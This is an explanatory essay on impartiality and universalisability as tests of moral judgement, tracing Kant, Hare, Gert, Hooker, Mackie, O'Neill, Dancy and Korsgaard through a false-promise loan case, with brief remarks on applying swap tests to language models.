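# Impartiality and universalisability as tests of moral reasoning, from Kant and Hare to the evaluation of AI systems

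## What impartiality and universalisability require of a moral judgement

Philosophers place two requirements on moral judgements, universalisability and impartiality. Universalisability requires anyone who judges one case a certain way to judge every case with the same universal features the same way. Impartiality, roughly, requires that a decision not depend on which particular people gain or lose by it. Versions of both appear in Immanuel Kant's ethics, in utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall) and in theories that derive moral rules from an imagined agreement. Philosophers have often used them to test moral reasoning because people can apply them without first agreeing on which moral views are true. In the 2020s researchers began to apply similar tests to AI systems that answer moral questions in words.

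A case adapted from one Kant used in 1785 shows how the two requirements apply. Tom needs money. He knows that he will not be able to pay it back, and that his friend Ruth will not lend him any unless he promises to repay her. So he promises, and she lends him the money.

Suppose a neighbour hears of this and says that Tom acted wrongly. To test whether her judgement is universalisable, we can ask whether she would say the same of anyone who made such a promise in such circumstances, including herself. To test whether it is impartial, we can ask whether it made any difference to her that she likes Ruth, who lost out, and doesn't like Tom, who gained. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

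Here, a moral judgement is a claim that an act is right, wrong or permissible, or that someone ought to do something. It differs from a statement of what the speaker wants. Ruth can say "I want my money back" without committing herself to anything about other lenders and borrowers. But if she says that Tom *ought* to repay her, she relies on some feature of the situation that might also be present when she is the one who owes money. R. M. Hare (1919–2002), the Oxford philosopher who made universalisability one of the two foundations of his ethics, put great weight on this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on his view, a man who says he ought to do something has taken on a principle, whereas there may be nothing to say to a man who merely announces what he will do.

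To find out which other cases the principle covers, one needs a universal description, meaning one that uses no proper names and no words such as "I", "here" or "now". For example, "Someone who expects to be unable to repay a loan promises a friend that he will repay it, in order to get the money" is a universal description, but "Tom lied to Ruth last Tuesday" is not. A name is allowed after a word such as "like", because "a man like Tom" picks out a kind of man, though rather vaguely, and not Tom himself.

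### Universal rules and general rules

Confusing "universal" with "general" has done a good deal of damage. Hare separated the two in a paper of the mid-1950s. A rule is universal if it refers to no individuals, which is a yes-or-no matter. It is general, as opposed to specific, to the degree that it covers a wide class of people or acts. Rules against lying, lying as a witness, and lying as a witness under oath are increasingly specific but equally universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hare ranks his clarity on this point as the most important of his indisputable contributions.

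In the loan case, "Nobody may make a promise that he expects to break" is universal and very general. "Nobody may make such a promise to a friend in order to borrow money, unless he needs the money for a child's medicine and has no other way to get it" is just as universal but far more specific. "Everyone must always keep promises made to Ruth" covers many people and promises, but it isn't universal, because it names Ruth.

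The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes two forms of a standard complaint about universal principles: that they are too abstract to guide anyone, and that they impose the same conduct on people in very different situations with "senseless and heartless uniformity". The two charges can't both be true of the same principle, since a principle too abstract to give guidance can't also dictate uniform conduct. Neither charge is about universality itself, because a universal rule can allow for a sick child, or for any other circumstance that can be described without naming particular people.

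Writing exceptions into a moral principle has a drawback, which van der Steen and Musschenga illustrate in *The issue of generality in ethics* (1992) with the example "killing is wrong". This principle is highly general, but most people accept exceptions to it, so it does not hold everywhere. If the exceptions are written in, the principle holds more widely and remains universal, but it becomes less general. Nobody can list every exception in advance, so the revised principle usually ends in a vague clause about other special conditions. Van der Steen and Musschenga conclude that no principle can have all of these virtues to the full, and that the principle's intended use should determine which to give up. Someone testing a judgement should keep universality, because without it they cannot tell which other cases the judgement covers.

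### Gert's definition of impartiality

The most widely discussed definition of impartiality comes from the American philosopher Bernard Gert. A person is impartial in a certain respect, towards a certain group, if and only if their actions in that respect are "not influenced at all by which member(s)" of the group benefit or suffer harm. The question "Is she impartial?" is therefore incomplete until we specify the respect, the group and the influence.

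The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) illustrates this with a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, yet prefer all five to other people's children in that same respect. She may also be impartial among the job candidates, but this is a quite different practice, because she judges the candidates on merit and doesn't consider merit at all when caring for her children.

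Impartiality in this sense is not necessarily good. The same entry gives the example of a serial killer who picks his victims for their resemblance to a celebrity, and who is therefore impartial with respect to their jobs and religion. In another example, a parent tosses a coin to decide which of two sons, Bill or Phil, gets a family heirloom. The toss is impartial between the sons, since neither son's identity influences the result. But the parent had already promised the heirloom to Phil several times, so the coin toss is the wrong procedure because it ignores a promise that ought to count. Anyone who tests a judgement for impartiality therefore has to say which influences the judge should exclude, and Gert's definition does not specify them.

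Impartial reasoning can lead to unequal treatment. A court that gave every accused person one year in jail, whether guilty or innocent, would treat them all equally but not justly. On a view that goes back to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, impartiality requires the court to treat each of them *as an equal*, which means going by each person's rights, legitimate claims and deserts. People disagree about what rights and deserts there are, so the distinction is hard to draw precisely, but it does show that treating people differently isn't in itself a sign of bias. If the neighbour blames Tom and sympathises with Ruth, she may be responding to the fact that one of them lied.

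The moral philosopher Brad Hooker thinks Gert's definition goes wrong here, because some good rules make it matter who benefits. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, he considers the rule that people should share the product of joint work in proportion to what each contributed. A manager who follows this rule deliberately gives some workers more than others, and Hooker wants to count that as impartial. He proposes that someone applies a rule impartially when the only distinctions guiding the decision are those the rule itself marks as relevant. He then imagines Ivan, who applies the sharing rule and counts physical strength as a larger contribution than planning. "Contribution" is vague, and this reading of it is defensible, but Ivan is not impartial because he adopts it out of a preference for strong people over clever ones.

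One can defend Gert by saying that the manager responds to productivity and not to *which* worker is productive. In practice the two accounts can work together. Gert's definition suggests that anyone can test a decision by swapping the people and seeing whether it changes. Hooker's correction adds that the swap must keep fixed any differences the rule properly counts. If Tom and Ruth change places entirely, so that Ruth is now the one who lies, the blame should move to Ruth.

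### How the two requirements come apart

A judgement can be universalisable and still badly biased. A racist might hold that the well-being of one race matters less than that of others. Race can be described without naming anybody, so he can apply his principle to every case in the same way. He may even insist that everyone ought to accept it, including the people it disadvantages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality concludes that his judgements could well pass a minimal version of the universalisability requirement. The minimal version does rule out making an exception of oneself by breaking a rule that one regards as binding on others.

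A person can also be impartial without making universalisable judgements. An arbitrator who settles every dispute about an unpaid loan by tossing a coin meets Gert's definition of impartiality, because who the parties are has no influence on him. But he will decide for the lender in one case and for the borrower in another that is identical in every universal feature, and he can't defend both decisions as correct. Hooker had complained in earlier work that Gert did not build consistency into impartiality, and this example shows why one might want to.

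### Mackie's three stages

If the racist can meet the minimal requirement, one response is to require more. In 1977, the philosopher J. L. Mackie distinguished three stages of universalisation, each more demanding than the last. The theologian Meilaender (1980) summarises them in *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me?*

At the first stage, one ignores merely numerical differences, meaning the bare fact that one person is not another. Mackie's example is an ascetic who forbids himself certain pleasures but doesn't condemn them in other people. If he thinks that he *ought* to abstain, the first stage rules out this tolerance. It does allow a strong man to favour ruthless competition for everybody, because his principle mentions no names. Tom can't say that his lie was all right because he is Tom, but he can say that anyone as short of money as he was may lie to a lender, provided he means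 it.

The second stage requires one to imagine being in the other person's place. The strong man has to ask whether he would want the life he would have if he were weak. Tom has to imagine lending the money and never getting it back. But each of them still judges by his own tastes. The strong man may admire self-reliance so much that he would rather be weak in a harsh world than comfortable in a soft one, and Tom may care so little about money that he wouldn't mind the loss.

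The third stage rules out that escape by having one imagine being in the other's place *with the other's preferences, values and ideals*. Tom's carelessness about money no longer matters, because he has to weigh what matters to Ruth. She is not careless about money, and perhaps she minds the lie even more than the loss.

The tests in the rest of the subject belong at different stages, though the sorting is rough:

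- The first stage is the home of the generalisation argument, which asks what would happen if everyone did the same, and of the swap test, in which a researcher exchanges the people in a case and compares a language model's verdicts.
- Kant's test, whether one can will one's principle of action as a universal law, also starts at the first stage. It comes close to the second when the agent has to consider that he might need help himself one day.
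- The Golden Rule, on its most familiar reading, is a second-stage test.
- Hare's mature test, whether one would accept the judgement in every position, is a third-stage test. So is that of the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined having an equal chance of being anyone affected.
- John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position, deals with the third-stage problem by another route. The choosers don't know their own ideals, so they can't favour them.

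Meilaender thinks that only the first stage could plausibly be part of what moral words mean, and he reports that Mackie had doubts even about that. Meilaender regards the third as a substantive moral position, perhaps useful for political compromise, which people may reject without misusing the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that hardly any judgement would survive if its author had to endorse it from every position. A convicted fraudster, for example, may well not endorse his own sentence. The third-stage tests therefore need some way of weighing preferences against each other, rather than giving each person a veto.

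Meilaender also denies that the first stage governs all of moral life. His best example is Captain Oates, who walked out of his tent in the Antarctic to die. A defender of Hare had argued that if Oates thought "I ought to walk away", he must have thought that anyone in his position who stayed would be to blame. Meilaender doubts this, because Oates may have found out what *he* had to do, given the ideals he had adopted, without thinking that others had the same duty. Meilaender would restrict universalisation mainly to basic duties that bind everyone, such as the duty not to kill one's companions for their food.

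A defender of universalisability could reply, as Meilaender partly suggests, that perhaps Oates was committed to the same judgement about anyone who shared both his situation and his ideals. That principle is universal, but it is so specific that it would seldom apply to anyone else, which makes it a very weak check on Oates's reasoning. The loan case does not raise this problem, because the judgement that one should not deceive a friend for money does not depend on a personal calling.

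### From the Golden Rule to language models

The oldest test of this kind is the Golden Rule, which appears in Luke's gospel as the instruction to treat others as one would have them treat oneself. People commonly explain it as imagining oneself in another's shoes. *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) contrasts this with another way to widen moral concern, proposed by the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. He urged people to extend to strangers the concern they already feel for those close to them, which doesn't require imagining oneself in the stranger's place.

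Kant published his test in 1785, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, and considered it superior to the Golden Rule. In the next century Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, held it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than any other's. Hare developed his theory in *The Language of Morals* (1952), *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981), and Rawls presented the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). All four philosophers had human reasoners in mind.

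Language models are the newest subjects of such tests. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. If a researcher describes the loan case to a model and asks whether Tom acted wrongly, the model generates a reply piece by piece. Its "verdict" is whatever part of that reply the researcher records as the answer, such as the word "wrong", a choice from a list or a number on a scale. Models often choose among likely continuations partly at random, so the same question about Tom and Ruth can produce "wrong" one time and "acceptable" the next.

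## Deciding which features of a case the test may use

Before the neighbour can ask whether she would judge every similar borrower as she judges Tom, she needs a description of what he did. Many descriptions are true of his act, and the result of the test depends largely on which one she picks. Suppose that Tom borrowed £400 from Ruth in a café on a wet afternoon, and that he is a left-handed piano tuner with a twin sister. Here are four descriptions, all of them true and none containing a name:

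- The café description: someone borrows £400 from a friend, in a café, on a wet afternoon, by making a promise that he expects to break.
- The bare description: someone borrows money from a friend.
- The piano tuner description: a left-handed piano tuner with a twin sister borrows money by making a promise that he expects to break.
- The fair description: someone who expects to be unable to repay a loan promises a friend that he will repay it, in order to get the money.

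The café description is too specific. Whatever the neighbour says about it, she will hardly ever meet another case that it covers, so her judgement commits her to almost nothing. The bare description is too broad. Most people would say that anyone may borrow from a friend, and this clears Tom only because the lie has dropped out. (A broad description can also be too harsh. "Someone says something false" puts Tom in the same class as a host who is hiding a surprise party.)

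Describing Tom as a left-handed piano tuner with a twin sister rigs the test in his favour. He can allow everyone who fits that description to make such promises and still condemn everyone else who makes them, because he is unlikely ever to lend money to someone who fits it. He could also narrow the description by adding that hardly anyone else is doing the same, which changes the answer when we ask what would happen if everyone did it. Only the fair description makes him consider what he would say about people who borrow from him.

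Philosophers call this the problem of relevant descriptions. Timmons argues in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (1997) that every universality test in ethics faces it, because all such tests bring a particular act under a general description. Without a principled way to choose the description, the same test can both permit and forbid the same act. The Kant scholar Onora O'Neill likewise thinks, in *Acting on Principle* (1975, reissued 2013), that the problem faces any theory that sets a condition on principles and claims to guide action. The simplest form of utilitarianism escapes it, as David Lyons pointed out in the 1960s, because how much good an act produces doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.

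### Sidgwick's principle and Anscombe's complaint

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that whoever judges an action right for himself implicitly judges it right "for all similar persons in similar circumstances". He regarded the Golden Rule as a loose version of this principle, because a man might want a partner in wrongdoing and gladly return the favour, and because two people may differ in ways that make it wrong for one to treat the other as the other may treat him. Sidgwick therefore stated the strict principle negatively. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different individuals. There must be some difference in their natures or circumstances that one can state as a reasonable ground for treating them differently.

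An obvious objection is that the requirement to treat similar cases alike is empty until someone explains "similar". Any two borrowers are alike in some respects and different in others, so a left-handed borrower could cite his handedness as a reason not to repay. Requiring a "reasonable ground" for different treatment rules this out, but only because we already believe that handedness has nothing to do with debts.

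Sidgwick conceded much of this. He said the principle doesn't give complete guidance, and that strictly speaking it only puts the burden of proof on a person who treats someone in a way he would complain of if it were done to him. I think "empty" is too strong a word for that. Tom would complain if a friend took his money in this way, so he has to name a difference between the two cases, which other people can then examine.

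 It is a modest result, but it gives the rest of the discussion something to build on.

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called Kant's rule about maxims "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". (A maxim is the principle a person acts on, stating the act, the purpose and often the circumstances.) She thought Kant was so strict about lying that he overlooked other relevant descriptions of a lie, such as one that also mentions the circumstances in which someone tells it. She made the same objection to the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who held that if an action falls under an established principle of utility, people should follow that principle. She replied that almost any action that falls under one such principle can be redescribed to fall under several.

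Insisting on true descriptions doesn't help, because one action can have several. *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) retells another of Anscombe's examples, in which a man pumps poisoned water into a house occupied by a group of Nazis. He is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants, all at the same time. Nobody would object to a world in which everyone moves their arms, but people would object to one in which everyone poisons the inhabitants of houses.

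### O'Neill: test the principle that guides the agent

O'Neill argued in 1975 that Kant had already said which description to use. The test applies to the agent's maxim, the principle on which the agent acts or proposes to act. Tom cannot choose whichever true description suits him, because only some of them match what he was trying to do.

This deals well with the four descriptions. Tom would have made the same promise on a dry morning in Ruth's kitchen, so the café and the weather aren't part of his maxim. His left hand isn't either, since it played no role in his plan. The bare description leaves out the promise, which does belong in his maxim, because he knew that Ruth wouldn't lend without one and he meant to get the money by making it. That leaves the fair description, or something close to it.

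People can be wrong about their own situation and motives. Tom may have persuaded himself that he was "tiding himself over", and that something would turn up before the money was due. If he sincerely acts on that principle, it is the one he should test, and it may well pass. O'Neill accepted this consequence. On her account, we can use Kant's theory to work out "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right". That helps Tom more than the neighbour, who wants to know whether he acted wrongly and can only guess at his maxim.

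O'Neill also urged agents to avoid ignorance, bias and self-deception in forming their maxims. Timmons doubts that she can say this without an account of relevance. When Tom makes a promise, he is ignorant of almost everything happening in his nervous system, but nobody thinks this spoils his maxim. Saying which kinds of ignorance do spoil it requires knowing which facts matter morally, which was the original question.

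In later work O'Neill argued that critics who stress the perception of moral features take the position of spectators. Someone deciding what to do can't inspect the act, because it doesn't exist yet. Noticing that one child is bullying another is important, but one still has to decide whether to step in. Vaccarino Bremner replies that the noticing already contributes much to the decision, because anyone who sees the scene as bullying rather than teasing has a reason to intervene before deliberating further.

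### Herman and Timmons: learn or derive what is relevant

Barbara Herman, another Kantian, gives that kind of noticing a separate role in moral judgment. People grow up learning what she calls rules of moral salience, which pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention. They are not themselves moral rules. A child who has learned that deceiving people is a serious matter does not yet know whether a particular deception is wrong, but she knows that if an action involves deception, the maxim she tests should mention it.

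Someone with an ordinary upbringing would reject three of the four descriptions almost at once. Nothing they have learned suggests that rain or left-handedness matters to a loan, and the bare description omits the deception. But this judgment is only as reliable as the upbringing behind it. If Tom's community had taught him that promises to people of Ruth's religion hardly count, he would include her religion in his maxim and think it relevant.

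Herman therefore looked for a firmer basis for the rules. She appealed to what Kant called the "fact of reason", our awareness of the moral law as binding on us, which she took to reveal what matters about moral agents. Vaccarino Bremner objects that Kant introduces this idea and then goes straight on to the Formula of Universal Law, his rule to act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will as a universal law. If the "moral law" in that passage is just the formula, it can't supply the descriptions that the formula needs. Vaccarino Bremner proposes instead that we use principles and cases to correct each other. When a case has a feature that our principles leave out, we can revise them to include it. This would give Tom's community a way to improve, though it wouldn't tell them in advance which feature they have overlooked.

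Timmons draws the relevant features from another of Kant's principles, which tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Timmons takes this principle to specify what makes acts right or wrong, and the Formula of Universal Law to give people a procedure for finding out whether an act is right or wrong. The relevant features are then those that affect people's capacity to choose and pursue their own ends. Some of these, such as the fact that an act is a lie, matter in every case, while others matter only in some. For instance, Kant asked whether a person should economise in youth or in old age, so age can be relevant to thrift even if it is irrelevant to many other questions.

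On this view, Tom's deception of Ruth belongs in the description because he got his money by giving her a false basis for her choice. The weather and his left hand have no such connection to her choice. This answer is more principled than an appeal to upbringing, but it makes the universality test depend on Kant's view of what matters about people. Someone who rejects that view has no reason to accept the descriptions it yields.

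### Hare: any universal feature, if one accepts the consequences

In a 1978 paper called "Relevance", which Timmons quotes, Hare denied that we can pick out the relevant features of a case neutrally before making the moral judgement. We can rule out proper names on formal grounds. But calling a feature relevant usually means treating it as a reason for or against some judgement, and this already brings in a moral principle.

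Hare lets Tom cite any universal feature, including being left-handed. Tom must then accept the same judgement wherever that feature occurs, in imaginary cases as well as real ones. If he says he may deceive Ruth, he must agree that someone would be allowed to deceive him if he were in exactly her situation, with her character and wishes.

This removes most of the advantage of a clever description. Tom can imagine being the lender in this café, even though few loans take place in cafés on wet afternoons. He can imagine being deceived by another left-handed piano tuner with a twin sister, even though he will probably never meet one. The bare description doesn't help him either, since Ruth's situation includes the lie whether he mentions it or not. With the fair description, he has to answer the same question more directly.

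Nearly all of this comes from putting Tom in Ruth's place. Gale points out in *Hare's Error* that the bare requirement to treat like cases alike excludes little, since even a consistent racist can meet it. Hare's answer also depends on what people will honestly accept. If Tom sincerely agrees that left-handed piano tuners may deceive him, Hare can't tell him that he has picked an irrelevant feature.

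### Winch: the same case and a different judge

All these answers assume that once we have the right description, everyone should reach the same verdict. In 1965 the British philosopher Peter Winch denied this for some cases. His example was Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, in which the sailor Budd strikes and kills a man who has falsely accused him. Captain Vere believes that Budd is innocent before God, but concludes that he must condemn him to death under naval law. Winch found that he himself could not have condemned Budd.

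*A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* defends Winch's view that Vere may have been right to condemn Budd while Winch would have been right to refuse. Many philosophers would say that at least one of the two must be wrong, perhaps because he misperceived the situation. According to an essay in The Montreal Review, Winch exempted only a certain class of first-person moral judgements from universalisability, those a person makes about what he himself must do.

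Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, replies that Winch's examples don't show universalisability to be useless. Alweiss argues that people face moral dilemmas only where moral theory fails to give them an answer, so the force of the dilemmas depends on theory. This may preserve a role for theory, but it doesn't show that Vere and Winch had to agree. Adding Vere's character to the description of his case could restore agreement, much as one might add Captain Oates's ideals to the description of his. Like the piano tuner description, the result might fit only one person without naming him.

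Vere still differs from Tom, because he doesn't appeal to his character to get something he wants. Winch's point was about what a serious person finds morally impossible to do, whereas Tom merely finds it convenient to lie. The neighbour's judgement also falls outside the exemption, because she is judging somebody else.

### Dancy: the same feature in a different case

Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, raises a broader challenge that applies even to the fair description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes particularists as holding that moral principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. Generalists reply that rational moral thought depends on a suitable supply of principles.

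Dancy adds features to a case one at a time, and each addition reverses the verdict. Causing someone pain is wrong. It is not wrong if the pain is a legal punishment for a recognised offence, but it is wrong after all if the court convicted the person unjustly. Dancy concludes that a feature can count against an act in one context and in favour of it in another.

We can do the same with the loan. Suppose Tom and Ruth are playing a board game in which players borrow toy money and bluff about repaying it. Tom's false promise is now part of the fun. But if Ruth believes the game has ended and hands him real money, the false promise is wrong again. A generalist can write these exceptions into the principle, but nobody can list every exception in advance, as van der Steen and Musschenga observed.

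Dancy used this point against Hare in an earlier paper, *On Moral Properties*. If certain properties make one act right, another act with those properties may still not be right, because it may have further properties that defeat them. So a verdict on one case doesn't automatically extend to every case that fits the same short description, even if the description is fair. The argument leaves one form of universalisability intact, which requires the same verdict on any two cases alike in *all* their universal features.

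Timmons would insist that a lie always counts against an act, though other considerations may outweigh it, and Dancy would deny that it always does. But both allow further features to change the final verdict. The neighbour can therefore apply her judgement of Tom to any other case that fits the fair description unless someone can name a further feature that makes a difference, which is Sidgwick's burden of proof again.

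### A procedure for choosing the features

None of these answers can replace moral judgement, but together they suggest a way to keep a description honest. The neighbour, who likes Ruth and dislikes Tom, could proceed as follows:

1. List the features of the case without using names, and include whatever each party would want to mention. Ruth would mention the false promise, so the bare description won't do. Tom would mention how badly he needed the money.
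2. Say why each feature matters. The promise matters because Ruth relied on it, and the £400 because that is what she stands to lose. If nobody can give a reason for including the weather or Tom's left hand, leave them out.
3. Ask whether each feature would still count in a case where it hurts one's own side. Suppose the neighbour holds it against Tom that he has borrowed from friends before. She should ask whether she would hold it against Ruth if Ruth had made the false promise.
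4. Only then decide which features may be exchanged. The names can change places freely, and so can the liking and disliking. The false promise must stay with the borrower, whoever that is.

The third step is meant to catch descriptions in which self-interest is harder to spot than in the piano tuner's. Hooker imagines a hardworking person who publicly supports rules that favour the hardworking. The rules name nobody, and a good rule might well reward hard work, so other people may accept them. But if she supports them partly because she benefits, her support is hardly unbiased. She could ask whether she would want the same rules in a year when illness had made her the slowest worker in the office. A "no" would suggest that her support depends partly on benefiting from the rules, though a "yes" wouldn't prove that her motives are pure, since she may think such a year unlikely.

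Two honest people can follow all four steps and end with different lists because they disagree about which features matter. They will then be running different tests, so each should say which features she held fixed. The order of the steps also matters. If the neighbour exchanges Tom and Ruth before making her list and finds that her verdict changes, she can always explain the change away by saying that some difference between them was relevant all along. Researchers who exchange the people in prompts for a language model have the same reason to settle their list before they look at any verdicts.

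## Kant's test: can the maxim be willed as a universal law?

Tom's maxim, stated honestly, is to borrow money when he needs it by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant gives two closely related ways to test it. Under the first, the Formula of Universal Law, Tom may act only on a maxim that he can at the same time will as a universal law. Under the second, which Kant applies to his examples, Tom must act as if his maxim were about to become a law of nature through his will. If it became one, everyone who needed money would always make false promises to get it.

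We can run the test in four steps:

1. State the maxim, including the circumstances and, where there is one, the purpose.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone in those circumstances acts on the maxim, and everyone knows it.
3. Ask whether such a world is conceivable. If it isn't, there is a contradiction in conception, and it is wrong to act on the maxim.
4. If the world is conceivable, ask whether you can will it while also willing to act on the maxim and to achieve your ends. If you can't, there is a contradiction in the will, and it is again wrong to act on the maxim.

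Kant didn't number the steps or name the two contradictions. Kleingeld (2017) writes in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that the names seem to date from the twentieth century and became common after O'Neill's *Acting on Principle*.

### The loan case in full

Kant's borrower is in the same position as Tom, and he still has enough conscience to ask whether such a promise would be wrong. Kant allows that making such promises might suit the man's interests for the rest of his life, so the test does not depend on the risk of getting caught.

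Suppose the maxim is a law. Everyone who believes himself to be in need promises whatever will get him the money, and none of them means it. Kant concludes that lenders would laugh at such promises as "vain pretense", so when Tom asks Ruth for £400 and promises to pay her back, she laughs. Nobody can get money by a false promise in that world. Tom's maxim therefore fails at the third step, because he can't will that world and also will to get the money that way.

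The argument depends on Ruth knowing about the law, since Tom's promise might still work if she didn't. Kleingeld argues that if they both know he won't repay, what he says to her isn't a promise at all, even if it sounds like one. On this reading, Kant's test doesn't require a forecast of whether trust would wear away over the years as lenders lost their money.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought the test was empty. Kant had used a similar example about a man who keeps money that someone deposited with him, and Hegel observed that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, replies that the contradiction is between a world without promises and Tom's plan, which requires him to make a promise and Ruth to accept it.

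Mill objected instead that Kant shows only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone adopting an immoral rule. If so, the test is an argument from bad collective results. Korsgaard considers whether defining a rational person as someone who opposes bad consequences could justify the word "contradiction". She thinks this would be circular, because it assumes the connection between reason and morality that Kant was trying to establish.

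### Suicide, neglected talents and the refusal to help

The suicide case is the weakest of Kant's four examples. A man who has lost hope after a series of misfortunes considers ending his life. His maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when living longer threatens more misery than pleasure. Kant says that self-love exists to further life, and that a nature in which it destroyed life would contradict itself. But the man isn't relying on self-love to serve its supposed purpose, in himself or in anyone else. Korsgaard points out that he can will that both the instinct and its purpose disappear, whereas Tom needs the practice that his maxim would destroy.

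In the next case, a well-off man prefers amusement to developing his abilities. Kant admits that a world of idlers could exist (he thought, without good evidence, that the South Sea Islanders lived in one). But he denies that the man can will such a world. He argues that a rational being necessarily wills that all his faculties develop, because they are useful for all sorts of purposes.

"All" seems too strong, since nobody has time to develop every talent. Kleingeld (2023) offers a more modest version in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*. Anyone who rationally wills an end also wills the means to it that are in their power. We can't predict what ends we will have in ten years, so we have to will the general ability to achieve them, which includes having some useful skills.

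Kant's last case is a prosperous man who sees other people struggling. He takes nothing from them and wishes them no harm, but he refuses to help. Kant thinks the human race could survive if everyone acted this way, perhaps better than it does when people chatter about sympathy and then cheat each other. The man still can't will his maxim as a universal law, because he might need help himself one day and the law would leave him no hope of getting it.

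A person who neither gives nor accepts help is a harder case for Kant's test. In 2017 Kleingeld conceded that Kant's argument, as she reconstructed it, doesn't rule out every principled refusal to help. By 2023 she thought such a person would be irrational, because he would sometimes adopt an end and reject the only means to it.

Kant ties the two contradictions to two kinds of duty. A perfect duty allows no exceptions for the sake of what we happen to want, and a maxim that violates one leads to a contradiction in conception. This is why Tom may not make his false promise even when he is desperate. A contradiction in the will goes with an imperfect duty, which leaves more room for choice. The duty to help others, for example, rules out never helping anyone, but the prosperous man may choose whom to help and how much to give.

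### What contradicts what

Kant didn't explain precisely what he meant by "contradiction", and interpreters have proposed at least four readings. On the false promise they differ only slightly:

- **Logical:** if everyone in need lied, repayment promises would cease to exist. Tom would have to conceive of a world in which he and others make such promises and in which there are none.
- **Teleological:** promising has the natural purpose of creating trust, and universal lying would make it unfit for that purpose.
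- **Practical** (Korsgaard's own view): the promise would no longer get Tom the money, so in willing the law he would be willing the failure of his own plan.
- **Volitional** (Kleingeld's view): Tom would will that he gets money by a false promise and also will that nobody does, himself included. Kleingeld notes that Kant put the word "simultaneously" into nearly all his main statements of the formula, and that commentators routinely leave it out.

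The practical reading also explains how the two kinds of contradiction differ. According to *About the Groundwork*, the lying borrower defeats an end he merely happens to have, getting the money, while the man who refuses to help defeats an end he has necessarily, his own happiness.

The readings give different results for killing. Korsgaard imagines someone who is second in line for a job and considers murdering the candidate ahead of him. On the logical reading, it is hard to find a contradiction in his maxim because killing, unlike the practice of promising, would still be possible if everyone did it.

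Paul Dietrichson, who defended a version of the logical reading, encountered this difficulty with the maxim of a mother who kills any baby weighing less than six pounds. He suggested that such maxims fail because they produce a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard objects that this would put the duty not to kill a child in the same class as the duty to help others, although the duty not to kill is plainly a strict one that the law may enforce. The teleological reading doesn't obviously do better, because a murderer needn't care about any purpose that killing defeats.

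On the practical reading, the murderer's plan would fail if everyone acted on it. He wants to get the job and keep it, but the next person who wanted it would kill him. Korsgaard adds that employers would probably change how they hire, perhaps by keeping candidates' names secret, so that murder would no longer get anyone hired. She admits that this may sound silly, but her point is that people who want something usually want to be secure in having it, and nobody is secure if violence is the normal way of getting things.

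Asking whether a maxim would defeat its own purpose if everyone acted on it doesn't rule out killing from hatred. The killer wants his enemy dead, and he could still achieve that if everyone killed the people they hated. Korsgaard concedes this. She says we can't reply that he also wants to survive, because he may be willing to die.

Kleingeld thinks that the maxim of killing people one hates does fail Kant's test on the volitional reading. A rational being wills the means to his present and future ends, so he can't also will a world in which other people kill him when they hate him. She applies the same argument to surgeons who secretly kill healthy passers-by and use their organs to save a larger number of patients. The practical reading gives no grounds for rejecting that maxim, since more people would survive if every surgeon followed it.

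Kleingeld's argument may rule out too much, however. Suppose someone's maxim is to kill an attacker if there is no other way to survive. If he wills this as a universal law, he wills that other people do the same to him if he attacks them, so his maxim seems to fail by her reasoning too. Her argument also depends on a claim about what every rational being wills, though she had criticised Korsgaard for adding assumptions about the will's "essential purposes". She replies that her claim comes from Kant himself, who argues for it shortly before he states the formula.

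Kant's text doesn't settle the dispute. *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* (Stapleford, 2007) defends the logical reading as more faithful to Kant than the practical one. Korsgaard thinks that Kant's wording supports the logical, teleological and practical readings in different places, and that he may not have noticed the differences. Anyone expressing the test in formal logic therefore has to choose a reading first.

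### Harmless maxims that fail

Some maxims fail the test although there is nothing wrong with acting on them. Philosophers call these cases false negatives. A man plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because everyone else is at church and the courts are empty. If everyone did this, the courts would be full. A collector buys toy trains and never sells them, but if nobody ever sold a toy train, he couldn't buy one. Such cases are a particular problem for the practical reading. The tennis player's plan works only because other people do something else, and that was supposed to be what was wrong with Tom's plan.

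One reply is that these aren't properly stated maxims. In a later essay, "Consistency in Action" (1985), O'Neill argued that a maxim is the underlying principle that guides a person's more specific choices. Someone who offers a visitor coffee may be acting on the principle of making visitors welcome, and would have offered something else if the coffee had run out. The tennis player's underlying principle is presumably to play when the courts are free. Everyone could act on that, since people would play at different times of the week and he would still get a court.

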